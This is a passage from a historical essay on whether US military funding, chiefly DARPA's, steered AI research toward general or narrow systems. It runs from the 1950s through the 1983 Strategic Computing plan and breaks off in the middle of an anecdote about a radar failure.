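# Has military demand pulled artificial intelligence toward general or narrow systems?

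## What general and narrow mean, and how military money reaches research

Armed forces, above all those of the United States, have paid for much of the research behind artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, reports that most US funding for the field from the 1960s to the 1990s came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense (DoD). People disagree about how that money shaped the field. One view is that military customers want machines for particular jobs, so their money draws researchers towards systems that do one thing well. Another is that DARPA and a few sister offices sustained open-ended work on machine intelligence for decades before it produced much practical return, and that today's broadly capable machines owe a good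 deal to that support.

The dispute bears on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do. Governments have begun to plan for it. In December 2025 the US Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out how the department should adopt and govern such systems. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

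Section 1535 does not order anyone to build anything. If a government did start its own project, and military customers reliably turn broad research into special-purpose tools, the project might produce excellent logistics or targeting software but fall behind private companies in general capability. If military customers don't have that effect, a defence ministry's budget could go into the most general system anyone knows how to make. Seventy years of military AI programmes are the closest thing to evidence on which outcome is more likely.

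### General systems, narrow systems and general methods

A general system handles many kinds of task, including ones its builders did not specify. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, and its builders design and test it only for those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, similarly describes general-purpose AI as performing a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". The distinction is imprecise, however. The report classifies AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to other problems, but many engineers would call a program that deals only with molecules narrow.

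It makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates it on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is at level 1 because it does one task and its skill doesn't transfer even to closely related ones. A Waymo driverless car is at level 2 because driving combines a set of related tasks. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 is at level 3 because it works across domains that draw on different abilities. A level 4 system would cover most human cognitive domains, and a level 5 system would cover all of them. On this scale, a vehicle that can cross open country may well be more general than one that follows a marked road, but both are well below a chatbot. This matters for military AI, where driverless vehicles come up often.

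Generality is also different from capability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind framework that treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided and looks for both high capability and high generality. AlphaGo was highly capable but not general. A programme that doubles the accuracy of a missile tracker makes the tracker more capable but no more general.

Methods need separate treatment from systems, because a general method can work across many tasks even if each system that engineers build with it is narrow. The National Research Council gives the example of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped physicians diagnose infectious blood diseases. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules and facts taken from human specialists. Its builders kept the medical rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that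 applied them, so the program could be reused with rules from other fields. The researchers called the version without medical rules EMYCIN, for "Empty MYCIN", and commercial toolmakers drew heavily on it. By the late 1990s, according to one estimate that the Council cites, organisations were using more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems. These were narrow products built with a fairly general technique.

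### Four levels of a programme

A funding programme can therefore be general in one respect and narrow in another, so it helps to distinguish four levels: the funder's stated aim, the work it pays for, the methods that result, and the systems people end up using.

In an invented example, a navy announces a programme to create a machine that can reason about anything that happens aboard a ship. Its contracts pay three teams to diagnose faults in one type of cooling pump. One team finds a way to trace faults through any network of connected parts, and telephone companies later adopt the method. The navy installs a program that monitors the pumps on a single class of frigate. The aim and the method were general, but the contracted work and the installed system were narrow. A critic of military funding could correctly cite the system on the frigates, and a defender could correctly cite the telephone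 companies' use of the method.

The four levels are not equally strong evidence. Stated aims are the easiest to produce, and a programme manager who needs money has good reason to promise thinking machines to one audience and a better weapon to another. Contracts are better evidence of what the funder was prepared to back, because they commit money. Methods and fielded systems are harder to fake, but they may reflect what was technically possible as much as what anybody wanted.

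### Push and pull

Scholars of innovation distinguish technology push, in which research follows technical promise and looks for applications afterwards, from demand pull, in which research is steered by an application that a customer has asked for. The history *Pushes and Pulls* traces the idea of demand pull to the 1960s, when scholars in several disciplines began to study innovation from the demand side. They contrasted it with the "linear model", in which science comes first and products follow.

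Defence differs from the commercial markets of many buyers and sellers that most writing on demand pull describes. *Applying the DARPA Model in Other Situations*, a chapter in a book about the agency, contrasts three arrangements. In the ordinary pipeline, researchers work apart from the companies that might use their results. In market-led innovation, firms modify existing products to suit new needs. The third is an "extended pipeline", which the chapter associates with the Defense Department and credits with many of DARPA's greatest successes. The department pays for the early research and, years later, buys the product. What it wants to buy can therefore shape that research, at least in principle.

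Push and pull can each lead to either general or narrow systems. A researcher who loves chess may write a program that plays only chess, without a customer asking for it. A commander who asks for an assistant that can take on any staff work is ordering a general system. Since 2023 defence agencies have been doing something close to that by buying general-purpose models, which are large models trained on broad data that users can apply to many tasks. Judging any programme therefore requires knowing what the customer asked for and how precisely they specified it.

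### From a research grant to a purchase

In the United States, how military money reaches research depends heavily on the stage of the work. The DoD sorts its research and development money by "budget activity", with codes that start at 6.1. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions, which the table below paraphrases. The last column shows roughly who controls the money.

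| Stage | What the money is for | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Knowledge, with no specific product in mind | DARPA and the research offices of the armed services |
| Applied research (6.2) | Possible answers to broad military needs, short of developing a system | DARPA and the service laboratories |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | Components and prototypes for experiments, to prove that a technology is feasible | DARPA and the service laboratories |
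| Component development and prototypes (6.4) | Trials of a particular system in realistic conditions | Mostly the armed services |
| System development and demonstration (6.5) | Engineering to meet validated requirements before full production | Mostly the armed services |
| Operational system development (6.7) | Upgrades to equipment that is in the field or cleared for full production | Mostly the armed services |
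| Procurement (a separate budget) | Purchase in quantity | Mostly the armed services |

Code 6.6 covers management and test ranges, and 6.8 a set of software pilots.

The first three stages together received $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the main research and development appropriation, while upgrades under 6.7 received $51.8 billion, or 37%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The early stages had a larger share a generation ago, at 21.5% in fiscal 2000, according to Sargent. They are still a large source of money for universities. DoD supplied 47% of federal funding for academic research in computer and information sciences in 2020.

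In his review *Computer technology* (2003), in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic writes that a Defense Secretary created DARPA over the objections of the military, which did not want a research organisation outside its control. That independence lets DARPA fund research with a high risk of failure. But the agency has no troops or fleets of its own, so even a technology that works still needs an armed service to adopt it, a step defence officials call transition. The services, Alic writes, have little tolerance for research without a close link to foreseeable uses in major weapons. A DARPA manager who wants a project to survive therefore has to consider the services' needs early.

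The services set out what they want in requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do. They buy and test systems against these statements. Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that brings in commercial technology, said in a 2024 interview, "All material funding of any scale is derived via the requirements process" (quoted in Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024, *Opening up Military Innovation*). A prototype can be popular and still have no production budget if there is no requirement for it.

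Requirements get more specific as a technology moves along, partly because somebody has to sign for the delivery. At the 6.2 stage, a sponsor can ask for better speech recognition in noise and judge whether the results look promising. At 6.5, the contract might call for a cockpit unit that recognises 150 commands, from any pilot, at a stated noise level, with no more than two errors in a hundred. The contractor needs to know what will count as finished, and the testers need a result they can pass or fail. A requirement that the unit understand whatever the pilot says would provide neither. The unit must also fit a particular aircraft, with its own power supply and wiring, and a mistake in flight can kill someone. Once engineers have the test, they design for it, and abilities it doesn't measure become a burden.

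Something similar happens to most technologies, including civilian ones, on their way to a paying customer. Comparing an open university grant from 1965 with a production contract from 1995 therefore mostly shows how grants differ from production contracts. A fair comparison uses projects at the same stage. Some technologies also skip the earlier stages of military funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the DoD relies more and more on products that companies develop for commercial markets, and a general-purpose model can already be general when the military acquires it.

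### What would show a pull

Budget shares are the easiest evidence to find. The National Research Council reprints figures for federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988. In 1988, when the total was $274 million, the DoD put about 22% of its part into basic research, while the civilian agencies put in about 78% of theirs. Much of this gap depends on how officials classified a single programme, though it may also reflect a strong military preference for application. DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing, its billion-dollar effort of 1983 to 1993 to create machine intelligence, as applied research. Applied work made up 58% of federal AI research in 1984 if that programme is included, but only 22% if it is not. The Council calls such categories "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence". Applied research is also not necessarily narrow, since the DoD defines it as research that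 addresses general military needs and stops short of any particular system.

Engineering choices made under a deadline show more directly how a milestone can narrow research. Suppose a team is building a vision system for all kinds of roads, then switches two months before a demonstration to a simpler program tuned to the demonstration track. If memos or interviews link the switch to the date, that is good evidence that the milestone narrowed the work. Whether the team returned to the broader approach afterward would show if the narrowing was temporary or lasting. The evidence is weaker if the broader approach was already failing, because the deadline then only hastened a decision the team would have made anyway.

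Neither test can show that the money made a difference because it was military. That requires comparing it with civilian or commercial funding of similar work in the same years, and little research does this. Alic criticizes the standard history of Strategic Computing, by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, for giving no sense of what DARPA or other agencies spent on similar work before or after the program. If company laboratories were abandoning general approaches at the same time, a narrowing inside DARPA needs no military explanation.

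The cleanest comparison available comes from a study of small-business grants in general, not AI. Howell and colleagues studied an Air Force scheme that ran two kinds of competition side by side. In the conventional kind, the Air Force named what it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open kind, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The economists studied 2,283 firms that had never won such a grant, comparing those just above the cut-off for an award with those just below, which should be much alike in other ways. An open award raised a firm's chance of a later DoD contract outside the scheme by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award raised neither, though it made the firm more likely to win another grant from the same scheme. Conventional awards did lead to more patenting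 when their topics were less specific.

This is strong evidence that the form of the request matters, and it counts against the assumption that the military must specify tightly what it wants in order to get something it will use. It does not settle whether military demand favors general or narrow systems, because patents and contracts measure novelty and uptake, not breadth. It also cannot show how a civilian funder would have behaved, because both competitions spent military money. If anything, it suggests that "military money" is too coarse a category, since the same air force got quite different results depending on how it asked.

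When a general project collapses and a narrow tool survives, that does not prove the funder wanted the tool. The general project may have needed computers that did not exist, rested on a wrong theory, or gone through too many managers, and any of these can end a civilian project too. In the invented case, the navy's admirals may have wanted the thinking ship all along and ended up with pump software because nobody could build anything better. A project may also be judged a failure too soon. Alic, writing ten years after Strategic Computing ended, thought it misleading to label the programme a failure, in part because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. Better evidence is what the funder did while the outcome was still open, especially whether it cut off general work that was still making progress.

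## 1955 to 1980: Broad grants and the turn to military relevance

Some of the earliest military money for machine intelligence went to very broad ideas. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, announced the perceptron, a machine based on a network of simple units with adjustable connections. Rosenblatt (1958) promised that it would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". When the network misclassified a pattern, a rule strengthened some connections and weakened others. Over many examples, it learned to sort patterns without a programmer specifying what distinguished them.

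The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center sponsored the Mark I, an electromechanical perceptron that identified optical patterns and was first demonstrated publicly on 23 June 1960. According to the archival note in SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory*, the claims made for it later turned out to be exaggerated. From 1959 the Office of Naval Research was also the main sponsor of Rosenblatt's research programme at Cornell University, which studied "intelligent systems" through theory, computer simulation and biological experiments. The programme was broad in its aim, work and methods, so the Navy was funding general research rather than ordering a device, although the Mark I itself was narrow.

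Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, found similar freedom at RAND, a think tank that the Air Force had set up after the Second World War. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he said that on his first day the head of the mathematics division told him he had bought Newell's time for the year and was giving it back. Newell joined a team that simulated an air-defence centre, where crews tracked imaginary Soviet aircraft on radar displays. His job was to generate the displays, so his first work with computers had nothing to do with arithmetic. In November 1954, a talk about a small pattern-recognition program convinced him that computers could process symbols of any kind.

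With Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, Newell went on to write the Logic Theorist (1956), which proved theorems in logic, and the General Problem Solver (1957), which applied one approach to many kinds of puzzle. The National Research Council reports that the Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist. The Air Force also got a training scheme for its air-defence crews from the simulations. A specific military problem had led to research on thinking in general, largely because RAND did not require Newell to keep working on that problem.

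Private funders also supported AI at the start. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and one of the organisers came from IBM. But around 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI. The military offices were more patient funders. IBM's change of mind is the closest thing to a commercial comparison for these years, though one company is weak evidence.

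### Licklider's office

The sums stayed small until 1962, when ARPA (DARPA's original name) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on air defence, wanted people and computers to solve problems together. He began with about $11 million for computing and behavioural science combined, according to *The Cold War Blank Check*, a chapter of a KubeDojo online course. He argued that advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct forces, would depend on AI. He and his successors used this argument to fund work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and graphics.

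Project MAC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, shows how such a grant worked. Licklider developed the proposal with Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague. He then apparently reviewed it alone and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. The office often decided on proposals within weeks, while other agencies took months or years. It funded whole laboratories, including their students and computers, and the largest centres' contracts ran for about three years at a time. Project MAC received $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

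Recipients promised little in return. Newell, by then at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), recalled that his group told ARPA in general terms what it had in mind and then did what it thought was right. The group had no dated milestones to meet and no prototype to deliver. ARPA relied instead on its managers' judgement of people. The managers came from the research community they funded, kept in touch with it, and could move money elsewhere if a laboratory stagnated.

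With this funding, Project MAC developed time-sharing, which lets many users work directly with one large computer by switching rapidly among them. IPTO made Stanford its third main AI centre after John McCarthy moved there in 1963, and a larger allocation in 1965 let the laboratory start five team projects. Later in the decade, IPTO paid for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to link its contractors' computers. The armed services took an interest only once the network had begun to work.

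At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the stated aim was narrower than the research. SRI's AI centre, which opened in 1966, set out to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", which suggests a scouting machine. The staff instead built Shakey, a laboratory robot that required basic research on planning, vision and language. STRIPS, the planning method they devised for it, outlasted the robot. When the funder's expectations later changed, critics judged the programme by its practical promise, which hurt SRI.

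The arrangement also had drawbacks. Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and researchers elsewhere with unfashionable ideas had few other places to apply. Licklider later returned to MIT to direct Project MAC. *ARPA and SCI*, a review essay on the agency's computing programmes, warns that managers who hand out grants on their own authority can end up with a slush fund for a closed circle. Few people at the time accused IPTO of that, but the freedom depended on who ran the office.

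### Orders for particular machines

While IPTO was paying for open-ended research, other parts of the military were ordering computers for specific purposes. The largest order was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an Air Force computer network meant to combine reports from many radars and direct fighters towards Soviet bombers. MIT designed the system, IBM built the computers, and the first went online on 1 July 1958.

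Military orders for narrow systems could produce general methods when the job was hard enough to need them. SAGE did one job, and some of its computers were still doing it in 1983, but it also advanced computer graphics, modems and networking, and IBM used the expertise in its commercial machines. Licklider had taken part in the study that led to SAGE, and several of the engineers who later built the ARPANET had worked on SAGE.

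In the 1950s and 1960s, military and intelligence agencies funded computer programs to translate Soviet scientific writing from Russian into English. The government sponsors eventually asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess the results. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. KubeDojo's course chapter *The DARPA SUR Program* dates the end of US funding for machine translation to that report.

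A narrow request steers research and also makes it much easier to cancel. The sponsors had asked for machine translation, and anyone could compare the quality and cost of a machine-translated page with those of a human translator's. Nobody could make that comparison for a grant to study problem solving, which is one reason such grants survived disappointing years.

### Congress and a new director ask for results

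IPTO's freedom began to shrink in 1969. Larry Roberts, who became its director that year, turned AI into a formal programme with its own budget line, which officials and Congress could then inspect. In November, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function or operation. The department could still fund basic research, but it had to name a military use for each project in advance.

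Congress dropped the strict wording a year later, but the department kept many of the procedures it had adopted to comply. Roberts recalled having to add development work so that he could defend the research, and writing submissions to Congress that stressed possible impact over theory. At first, this probably changed the paperwork more than the laboratory research. The National Research Council finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, although demands for interim reports and tangible results grew.

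Researchers objected more to the milestones than to the paperwork. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes a proposal that had to be completely restructured to include them, and quotes Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objecting that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". When Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974, he could not get approval for a new research programme on managing information.

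Some of the pressure came from outside the military. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's civilian science research council and singled out robotics for criticism. The Department of Defense then set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money out of robotics and towards work with a stated mission.

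George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, pushed hardest for military relevance. He read every funding order before signing it. In an oral-history interview with DARPA (2007), he listed the questions he asked about each project, which the staff called his "Catechism". Researchers had to explain, without jargon, what they were trying to do, how people did it at present, what was new in their approach, and what difference success would make to national security. They also had to state the risks, cost and duration, and what would serve as "the midterm and final exams".

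AI researchers objected. One visitor told Heilmeier that his job was to get them the money, not to ask questions. He responded by giving the field particular problems. He wanted a program that could identify Morse code operators by the rhythm of their tapping, and another that could detect submarines from the wavy lines that sonar equipment drew on paper, as experienced Navy staff could. Several university scientists took on these problems and, by his account, were reasonably successful.

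Thirty years later, Heilmeier remembered the outcome as a bargain in which researchers worked on near-term military problems and DARPA went on funding basic research. Newell remembered the period as one of attempted cuts. The budget figures are consistent with both accounts. About 60% of IPTO's money went to basic research at the start of the 1970s, compared with 42% in fiscal 1980. "Basic research" is a loose label, but relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size. Still, a large part of the open-ended work continued under Heilmeier, who openly disliked the way researchers had been getting their money.

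### The speech programme of 1971 to 1976

Speech Understanding Research, which Roberts started in 1971, was to be tested at the end against goals set at the start. He funded it at $3 million a year for five years, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He hoped for a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker. At a meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalled that the original request was also for the system to work in noisy surroundings, respond immediately and be ready in three years. After a couple of days' discussion, the experts said this was impossible, but that an easier version might be feasible in five years.

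*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reproduces the resulting targets. By 1976 a system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the grammar could be "highly artificial" and the task tightly constrained. It had to get the meaning right in more than 90% of sentences. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech, on a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second.

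The expert panel, which included Newell and Licklider, narrowed the goal because the wider one was out of reach. Woods described an experiment that explains why the panel wanted a restricted language. People who tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound frequencies over time, were wrong about 25% of the time even when they could offer several guesses. Once they could also search the vocabulary and use their sense of which words made a meaningful sentence, they identified 96% of the words. The sounds alone did not carry enough information, and a small vocabulary with a strict grammar supplied much of what was missing.

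Two systems from Carnegie Mellon handled that problem in different ways. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as how sounds form syllables or how words form phrases. The programs communicated through a shared database called the blackboard, where each posted its guesses with a confidence rating and any other program could extend them. In one test, someone asked a library system, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Hearsay-II built "are any" and "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" as separate fragments, then joined them when it found that they were adjacent and that the result was grammatical. Engineers could apply this design to another subject by keeping the blackboard and replacing the programs.

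Before Harpy could recognize speech, its compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the ways sounds change between words into a single network, in which each path was a sentence the system could accept. For a vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy then matched incoming speech against the network from left to right and kept only the paths that scored close to the best one, a method called beam search. *The Harpy speech recognition system* describes how the design grew out of a comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Harpy was fast, but any new kind of knowledge had to fit the form of the network, and a richer language made the network very large.

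Four systems reached the final tests in September 1976. The table gives their results, which Erman and colleagues reprint. "Possible next words" is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point, so a higher figure means a freer language and a harder task. The last column gives the millions of computer instructions used per second of speech. The target was about 300.

| System | Builder | Test sentences and speakers | Possible next words | Sentences with the wrong meaning | Computing needed |
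|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 from 5 people | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 from 1 person | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | BBN | 124 from 3 people | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 54 from 1 person | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. HWIM's 56% does not show that BBN had the worse design, because only the two Carnegie Mellon systems faced the same task and test data, and BBN let its users speak far more freely. The targets limited errors but set no minimum for how freely people could phrase a request, which gave an advantage to the teams that restricted language the most.

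The deadline also favoured Harpy. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II and so had a stake in the comparison, attribute Harpy's lead partly to its efficient search and its better handling of the joins between words. They also point out that Harpy's builders had tuned it much more thoroughly, because they had fixed its design earlier and could test it with few resources. Hearsay-II's final set of programs dated only from August 1976, a month before the deadline. Builders of a flexible design are tempted to keep changing it, which puts them at a disadvantage when the test date is fixed.

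Hearsay-II's design was later reused more widely than Harpy's. By 1980 researchers had adapted its blackboard framework to protein crystallography, image understanding, dialogue comprehension and interpreting signals from several sensors at once. One researcher had also applied the structure of Harpy, the narrower system, to images. But the blackboard's usefulness in crystallography had no bearing on an assessment made in 1976.

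DARPA ended the programme without the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. Money was already short before the results came in. In November 1975 Major Carlstrom, who managed the work at IPTO, told the workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that DARPA would probably find it hard to continue at the same level. Managers may also have thought the programme had failed, since the teams had not settled all the details of testing at the outset, and people in DARPA and the research community disagreed about whether Harpy's result counted. Heilmeier's scepticism about speech research made renewal even less likely, and a disputed success had little chance of changing his mind, though a clearer one might have.

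The other talks at that workshop give some idea of what the likely users wanted. The Army's tactical data project presented a word-recognition system, and the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian agency, described work on isolated words from a small vocabulary. Both projects were less ambitious than DARPA's. IBM kept investing in continuous speech after DARPA stopped, and DARPA returned to the subject in 1984. IBM was the more patient funder in this case, the reverse of what had happened with AI around 1960.

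### Military preference or managers' freedom

Military funding before 1969 could be read as a preference for general research. The Navy supported Rosenblatt's broad programme, the Air Force paid for a program called the General Problem Solver, and ARPA accepted Licklider's argument that command and control needed AI as a whole. This support lasted more than a decade, too long to be an oversight.

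The people who would have used the machines rarely asked for general ones. They asked for air defence and translation, and later for help with Morse code and sonar. The broad grants came from research offices whose managers had usually come from universities or research firms and often returned to them. When a director with different views arrived, the balance of IPTO's spending changed within a few years, which suggests that the military had no settled preference for generality.

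A few unusually free managers at IPTO can't be the whole explanation either, because the same thing had happened elsewhere before the office existed. In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project on a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, the head of a laboratory that ran on military money. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in exchange helped to supervise six graduate students. Someone with military funds picked capable people and let them choose their own problems in at least three places besides IPTO, namely MIT, the Navy's research office and RAND. The Cold War defence establishment allowed this, even if it had no particular wish for general machines.

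Mansfield and Heilmeier sped up the narrowing of the 1970s, but it was already partly under way and also had civilian causes. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements, began in 1965 because its creators wanted to study scientific reasoning within one field. Its first grant came from the civilian space agency NASA, which was considering landing unmanned craft on other planets. Many younger AI researchers were moving towards practical problems of their own accord, and Lighthill's doubts had nothing to do with weapons.

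On balance, military agencies in these years seem to have tolerated general research rather than preferred it. They paid for it as long as the managers closest to it were free to choose what to fund and nobody above them insisted on a particular result. That freedom was easy to take away, but a new manager could bring some of it back. Robert Kahn, who became director of IPTO in 1979, accepted the job on condition that its budget would grow, and he wanted to restore open funding for basic research.

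## 1982 to 1983: The dispute over what Strategic Computing should fund

Kahn got more money for computer research after 1979, but less than he thought the field could use. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces the billion-dollar programme to the autumn of 1981, when the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, asked the staff for ideas. Kahn proposed a large research initiative because he believed that microelectronics, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and that industry could take up the results.

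Cooper liked the idea. He was an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and he wanted DARPA to work more closely with industry. About half of DARPA's budget went to companies, compared with 80% or more of NASA's. Most of DARPA's computing money went to universities, and Cooper thought this produced too many paper studies and too few practical applications.

The two men agreed that the research would eventually have important military uses, but they spent the next two years disagreeing about whether to name those uses in advance.

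### Kahn's case for generic applications

In his first draft, of September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He divided the work into microelectronics, supercomputers, "generic applications" and "specific applications". The generic applications were really AI research, and he listed sixteen of them, including speech understanding, text comprehension, image understanding and planning aids. The specific applications were products such as a pilot's assistant or a program for interpreting photographs. Developers would assemble these from the generic parts, which would be "simply used rather than rebuilt".

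Roland and Shiman compare this to an earlier change in hardware. Engineers had to reconnect the switches of ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, for each new kind of problem. Later computers kept their instructions in memory, so the same circuits could run any program. Kahn wanted software to be just as reusable. For example, a single program for combining data would work with every database. He expected only one or two specific applications to get far within the six years.

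Kahn argued that nobody could say what research at the edge of knowledge would produce, or when. He liked to compare it to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West. Asking for a list of applications beforehand was like asking the explorers to describe what they would find. They chose their route partly by what they learned on the way, and Kahn wanted to move money the same way, towards new openings and away from dead ends. He worried that a dated milestone could count against a good line of research simply because it was slow, since only hindsight would show which path had been the direct one. The speech programme of the 1970s gives his worry some support, as its fixed test favoured the system whose builders had settled their design early.

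But this approach gave outsiders no way to tell slow research from failing research. It also meant Congress would have to rely on people with a stake in the answer. Newell boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves", meaning the leading AI researchers, and described Kahn as their agent in Washington.

### Cooper's case for dated applications

Cooper wanted to know how anyone would measure success, and what the extra $100 million would buy if the programme cost $700 million rather than $600 million. Kahn wanted to build up the "technology base", DARPA's name for shared research in chips, computers and software that many applications can use. Cooper thought the phrase meant little to anyone outside computing. When he raised the idea with influential members of Congress and their aides, they were friendly but told him that so much new money would need a clear and hard-hitting proposal.

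Kahn and his colleagues thought Cooper was bringing in NASA's way of working, which they associated with the Apollo moon landings. Under that approach, planners choose a difficult goal that foreseeable technology can reach, list the steps towards it and give each step a date. Kahn's group objected that Apollo's engineers had known their goal and how to reach it from the start, whereas nobody knew how to achieve machine intelligence.

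Cooper had better reasons than pleasing Congress to want working demonstrations. Good research often went unused. The armed services had declined to adopt stealth aircraft until DARPA paid for the prototypes, and the computer companies that he and Kahn visited showed little interest in their plan. Roland and Shiman doubt that industry was as sluggish as Cooper remembered, because in 1982 forty US firms founded a joint body to fund university research on semiconductors. Still, a working demonstration for a specific user was a plausible way to get research adopted.

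An application could also make research broader. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who took charge of IPTO in 1985, saw that computer vision specialists had tended to work on small, self-contained problems and had not combined their results into a working system. A vehicle that has to see where it is going needs the whole system. Cooper's approach had an advantage over Kahn's here, because researchers who are free to choose their own problems may choose narrow ones.

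### Three drafts

Kahn's second draft, of May 1983, gave Cooper much of what he had asked for. Kahn now called the work "an engineering development program" and set numerical targets, such as speech recognition with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place like a cockpit. He named three applications and proposed spending $130.5 million on them, 19% of the $689 million he wanted for the first phase.

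Cooper still doubted that Kahn could sell the plan. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper turned to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had joined DARPA from Xerox's Palo Alto research centre the month before. Conway took a team, mostly from IPTO, to a contractor's offices outside Washington and rewrote the plan from scratch, using Kahn's ideas. Kahn found the result "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the missing timetables, but only if neither his name nor Conway's appeared on the plan.

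To set dates for the milestones that were supposed to hold researchers to account, Kahn started with the researchers' own forecasts. He asked computer scientists, most of them from the community DARPA already funded, to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible.

| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
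|---|---|---|---|
| Main author | Kahn | Kahn | Conway's team, with timetables from Kahn |
| Duration | 6 years | 10 years in two phases | 10 years |
| Proposed cost | $648m to $730m | $689m for the first phase | About $600m for the first five years |
| AI abilities to develop | 16 | 12 | 4 at the start |
| Military applications | Seven possibilities, including a pilot's assistant | Pilot's assistant, battle management, autonomous underwater vehicle | Pilot's associate, naval battle management, autonomous land vehicle |

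The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), reversed Kahn's reasoning. He had expected better chips to make better computers possible, and those computers to run better AI, which would lead to applications. Under the October plan, the applications determined what was required of the AI, which in turn determined the requirements for the computers and then the chips.

The planners used the demands of machine vision to justify paying for computers with many processors working in parallel. An experimental university robot could find its way down a corridor, but it needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. To move at walking pace, it would need roughly a thousand times as much computing power. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could cross open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It estimated that the vision system would eventually need a trillion operations a second,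 when affordable machines managed fewer than 100 million.

Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, calls the rewriting a clear move from push to pull. She also warns against taking such documents at face value, because officials competing for limited money tend to play down problems. Kahn's outlook survived in places, such as DARPA's caution that its timetables were open to new technologies and were not a fixed schedule.

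### The radar that lost four aircraft

The plan's military case began with the failure of a computer-controlled radar in what DARPA called "a recent conflict". The radar was supposed to find and follow aircraft automatically, however they maneuvered. The enemy owned the same model and had worked out how to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the central point between them until it had lost all four.

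The logical fix was simple, but the crews in the field could not put it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test a solution, and fly the new software out. Even as a crash programme, this took several days.

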